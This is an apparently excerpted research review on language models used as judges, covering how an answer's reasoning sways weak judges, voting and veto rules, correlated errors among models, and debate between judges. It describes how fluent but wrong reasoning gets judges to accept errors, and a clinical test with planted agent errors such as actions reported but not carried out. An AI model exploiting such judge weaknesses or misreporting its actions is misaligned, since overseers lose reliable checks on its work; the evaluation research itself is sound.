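The reasoning misled the weaker judges. Qwen3-8B rejected half of the wrong answers when it saw them alone, but only one in seven when it also read the reasoning for them. In one case, the answer named the wrong woman as the girl in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The reasoning first placed the song on the wrong album and then gave a consistent story, which weak judges accepted.

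Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can make some use of the reasoning as evidence, but the judges' false alarms weaken that conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more wrong answers once it saw the reasoning, but it also rejected 44% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy fell. Its plain accuracy still rose from 76% to 84%, because most of the answers were wrong and it had become stricter. Of the judges in the table, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

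When DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, wrote the reasoning, all the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading it. The researchers suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

To find out what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They then made all four statements false. About 45% of the answers in this test were correct.

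| Judge | Accepted with original reasoning | With true, irrelevant statements | With false, irrelevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 18% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24% | 1% | 0% |

Interrupting the reasoning, even with true statements, caused most of the change. DeepSeek-V3.1 then rejected almost every answer, including nearly all the correct ones, although the interruption had no bearing on whether the answer was right. Making the statements false lowered acceptance further for Qwen3-8B but not for GPT-4o. The true statements lowered acceptance less when they came at the end of the reasoning, where Qwen3-8B still accepted 86% of the answers and GPT-4o 39%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 2%. Fluent text persuaded the strong judges less easily than the weak ones, but the strong judges still treated a break in fluency as evidence that the answer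 was wrong.

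## Panels of judges

Operators use panels of judges in the hope that if one judge misses an error or is misled by a surface cue, the others will judge correctly. Whether a panel catches more errors than its members do individually depends on how their verdicts are combined and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Under a majority vote, the panel rejects an answer if more than half of the judges reject it. Suppose three judges each catch 60% of errors, independently of one another. Exactly two of them catch a given error with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three do so with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority therefore catches 64.8% of errors. If each judge catches only 30%, the same calculation gives 21.6%, so the panel does worse than any of its members. Majority voting therefore improves detection only for errors that most judges catch.

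The operator can instead reject an answer if any judge objects. Three judges that each catch 60% of errors then catch 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% together. But if each judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound answers, the panel rejects 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of them.

| Rule | Detection if each judge catches 60% | Detection if each judge catches 30% | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
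| One judge | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.75 and 0.60 |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0.81 and 0.59 |
| Any objection | 93.6% | 65.7% | 27.1% | 0.83 and 0.69 |

When judges catch 60% of errors, the majority vote helps mostly by raising fewer false alarms, while the any-objection rule helps by catching more errors.

If judges give scores, a panel can also average them, which takes account of how bad each judge thinks an answer is. With a pass mark of 5 and scores of 6, 6 and 1, a majority would pass the answer but the average of 4.3 would fail it. With scores of 4, 4 and 9, one generous judge would raise the average to 5.7 and pass an answer that the other two would fail. As in Apollo's test, averaging does not correct a tendency that all the judges share.

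Judges on the same panel can differ widely in strictness. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) grades answers point by point with a majority vote of three models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the points, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 88.9% of the points, where Gemini's vote could not change the result.

### The effective number of votes

The figures for three judges assume that their mistakes are independent. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation r, the average of n verdicts is noisier than it would be with independent judges, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel then removes only as much noise as a smaller number of independent judges would:

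effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of votes equals n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. Nine judges are worth two votes when 1 + 8r = 4.5, or when r is about 0.44. As a panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a very large panel would be worth about 2.3 votes.

Suppose that three judges give a single shared verdict on 44% of answers and judge the rest independently, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.44. If each judge still catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound answers, a majority vote catches 62.7% of errors with a false alarm rate of 6.0%. Under the any-objection rule, the panel catches 78.8% with a false alarm rate of 19.6%. Balanced accuracy is 0.78 for the majority vote and 0.80 for the any-objection rule, compared with 0.75 for a single judge, so correlation removes part of the panel's advantage.

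### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

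Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this, because when the key was wrong, two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the most accurate models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If a weaker model answers 60 correctly, all among those 80, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 others, the judge credits it with 72 correct answers. A stronger model that answers 90 correctly, including all of the judge's 80,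 would get credit for only 86 if it shared six of the judge's wrong answers. Adding judges that gave the same wrong answers would not correct these scores.

A different kind of judge may still repeat a mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a sample of 84 confident errors by one decision model. Three language-model judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. Some of these may not be real errors, because the grading instructions may have clearly supported an answer that the human label contradicted.

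In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the four tests, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. The correct label in these three tests was the majority view of 100 people. The fourth test used answer pairs from RewardBench. Kohli also simulated how often a majority would have been right if the judges' errors had been independent.

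| Test | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, although an operator would need labelled examples to know which member that was. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. With one exception, more complex vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. The exception was an unstable method that did better on RewardBench but worse than a plain majority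 vote on AlphaNLI.

Some of the MNLI items are ambiguous, so a judge's answer may be defensible even when most people disagree with it. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Whether different models miss different errors

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from two companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models when they compared panels on 400 RewardBench pairs and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety.

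| Panel | RewardBench: average judge / majority | Effective votes | PKU-SafeRLHF: average judge / majority | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% / 93.3% | 1.41 | 71% / 68.0% | 1.37 |
| Five small open models | 66% / 70.5% | 2.77 | 65% / 69.0% | 2.32 |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% / 91.5% | 3.83 | 67% / 71.3% | 3.11 |

The three frontier models, each from a different company, provided fewer than 1.5 effective votes. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and small models, with a correlation of 0.07 on RewardBench, so the panel that mixed the two groups had the highest number of effective votes. On RewardBench, however, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three frontier models because its extra votes came from much weaker judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel did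 best. The majority vote of the three frontier models scored below their individual average on that dataset, possibly because Hossain and colleagues counted ties as wrong.

The strongest evidence that judges miss different errors comes from planted mistakes in mathematics. Together, the three judges that Mittal and Arike tested could catch over 98% of the altered steps, but only if an operator acted on every objection, even from a single judge. The false alarm rate would then be at least 30%, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone has that rate, and about 44% if the judges' false alarms were independent.

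### Majority votes and vetoes on flawed answers

In Ghafouri's clinical test, taking a majority vote of six judges improved detection of some planted errors and worsened detection of others. The table compares the judges' average detection rate with the majority vote's.

| Planted error | Average judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 80% | 90% |
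| Laboratory result ignored | 78% | 85% |
| Value misreported from the patient's file | 49% | 35% |
| All 416 errors | 84% | 87% |

The majority caught more of the errors that most judges already caught, but fewer of the misreported values, which were the hardest to detect. The overall detection rate does not show this loss.

Letting a minority of judges reject an item can catch some of the errors that a majority vote misses. Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to check feedback on student programs. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges marked invalid caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They chose the threshold of four using human labels, so an operator would need some labelled examples to set it.

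The majority probably caught more errors in this test because the judges' verdicts were correlated. If 14 independent judges each caught 20% of the errors, at least half of the judges would object to only about 1% of the invalid feedback. The actual majority caught far more, which suggests that the judges tended to notice the same errors.

The veto panel had a balanced accuracy of 0.63, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its members, reached 0.69 alone. Gemini caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. The panel would suit an operator who needs few false alarms, but Gemini alone would catch more errors.

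A single objection can be enough to reject an answer when the judge has to point to a specific mistake. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had one model check a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and rejected the proof as soon as any check found an error. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, this raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82% and its false alarm rate from 8% to 15%. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.83. Majority voting over repeated checks of the whole proof made almost no difference.

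Some of the extra supposed false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of those from GPT-5-mini and found that ten were critical errors, six were minor errors and four were nonsense. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The any-objection rule therefore works best with judges that rarely report errors that don't exist.

### Debate among judges

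In a debate, judges read each other's verdicts or arguments before the panel decides. The review *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes ChatEval, an early system in which models with different assigned roles discuss an answer. It reports that ChatEval's correlation with human judgments was roughly 10% to 16% higher than a single judge's. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a critic is encouraged to disagree with the main judge, which then gives the final verdict. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), two debaters argue opposite sides of whether a response contains an error, and a third model decides.

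Debate can make judges agree without making them more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven judges assessed 600 computer programs, first alone and then in three rounds in which they saw each other's verdicts and short explanations. Any errors in the programs were ones that models had made on their own, and a full set of tests determined which programs were correct. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, so the debate removed a useful warning.

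Most of this agreement did not come from good arguments. Asking the judges to reconsider without seeing other verdicts produced 80% of the increase in unanimity. Showing them the other judges' verdicts without explanations produced 91%, and showing random verdicts with stock explanations produced 69%. These results cover relatively easy programs, because unreadable verdicts were more common on programs the judges disagreed about.

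Other tests give little reason to prefer debate to using the strongest judge alone. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a reference answer and found that debate lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. When Yang and colleagues paired a weak judge with a strong one, accuracy rose by up to 32 points from the first round to the last. But the pair of Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 finished at 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The gains are also uncertain because the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer, and the researchers did not log how often this happened.

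The minority in a debate between models can be right, but it is hard to know when. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) examined three-model debates on six sets of questions and found that the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where the models disagreed. When a small classifier trained on records of the debates overturned the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. A language model given the same job overturned more correct decisions than wrong ones.

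### When a panel beats one stronger judge

A panel has the best chance of beating its strongest member when the other judges are nearly as accurate and make different mistakes. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right with probability q, all independently. The majority is right with probability 1.8q − 0.8q², which exceeds 90% only if q is above 75%. If the two weaker judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the strong judge alone would be more accurate. When the judges' errors are correlated, the weaker judges usually need to be even more accurate for the panel to beat the strong judge.

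Ghafouri's panel did only slightly better than its best judge, because the judges' errors largely overlapped. The panel's detection rate minus its false alarm rate was about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. In Laddha and colleagues' test, the best panel of three beat the best judge by only 0.06 percentage points. Repeating one judge tends to add even less. Yang and colleagues found that taking five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

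Asking the same model several times and taking a vote can still work better than using a larger model that doesn't suit the task. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave every judge the same 300 claims and evidence. A 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims, and a vote of five readings by the same model was right on 196. The 27-billion-parameter model from that family was right on only 156, because it more often gave no verdict and was no more accurate when it gave one. A more elaborate procedure, in which some models proposed evidence and another checked it, got 153 to 164 right. A checker from a different model family did not make more independent errors.

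When the larger model is much better at the task, extra votes from the smaller model may not be enough to match it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of multiple-choice questions in which every voting and debate arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version.

A different source of evidence can help more than another language model. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), a panel of seven judges was right on 82.4% of 3,241 programs. Where the panel had split four to three, Shu replaced one majority vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. This raised overall accuracy to 85.6%, but the test results alone were right 87.6% of the time, so using them without the panel would have been more accurate. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 had margins wider than four to three, which a single replacement vote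 could not overturn. The replacement also has to come before any debate. In Shu's debate experiment, such a vote corrected a few decisions when used before the debate but none after even one round.

Ghafouri combined the judges' majority with a program that checks the agent's steps against fixed rules. The majority caught 87% of the planted errors and the program caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The program caught 70% of the misreported values, the type of error the majority missed most often. It is unknown how many false alarms the program adds, because Ghafouri chose the correct records partly by requiring them to pass it.
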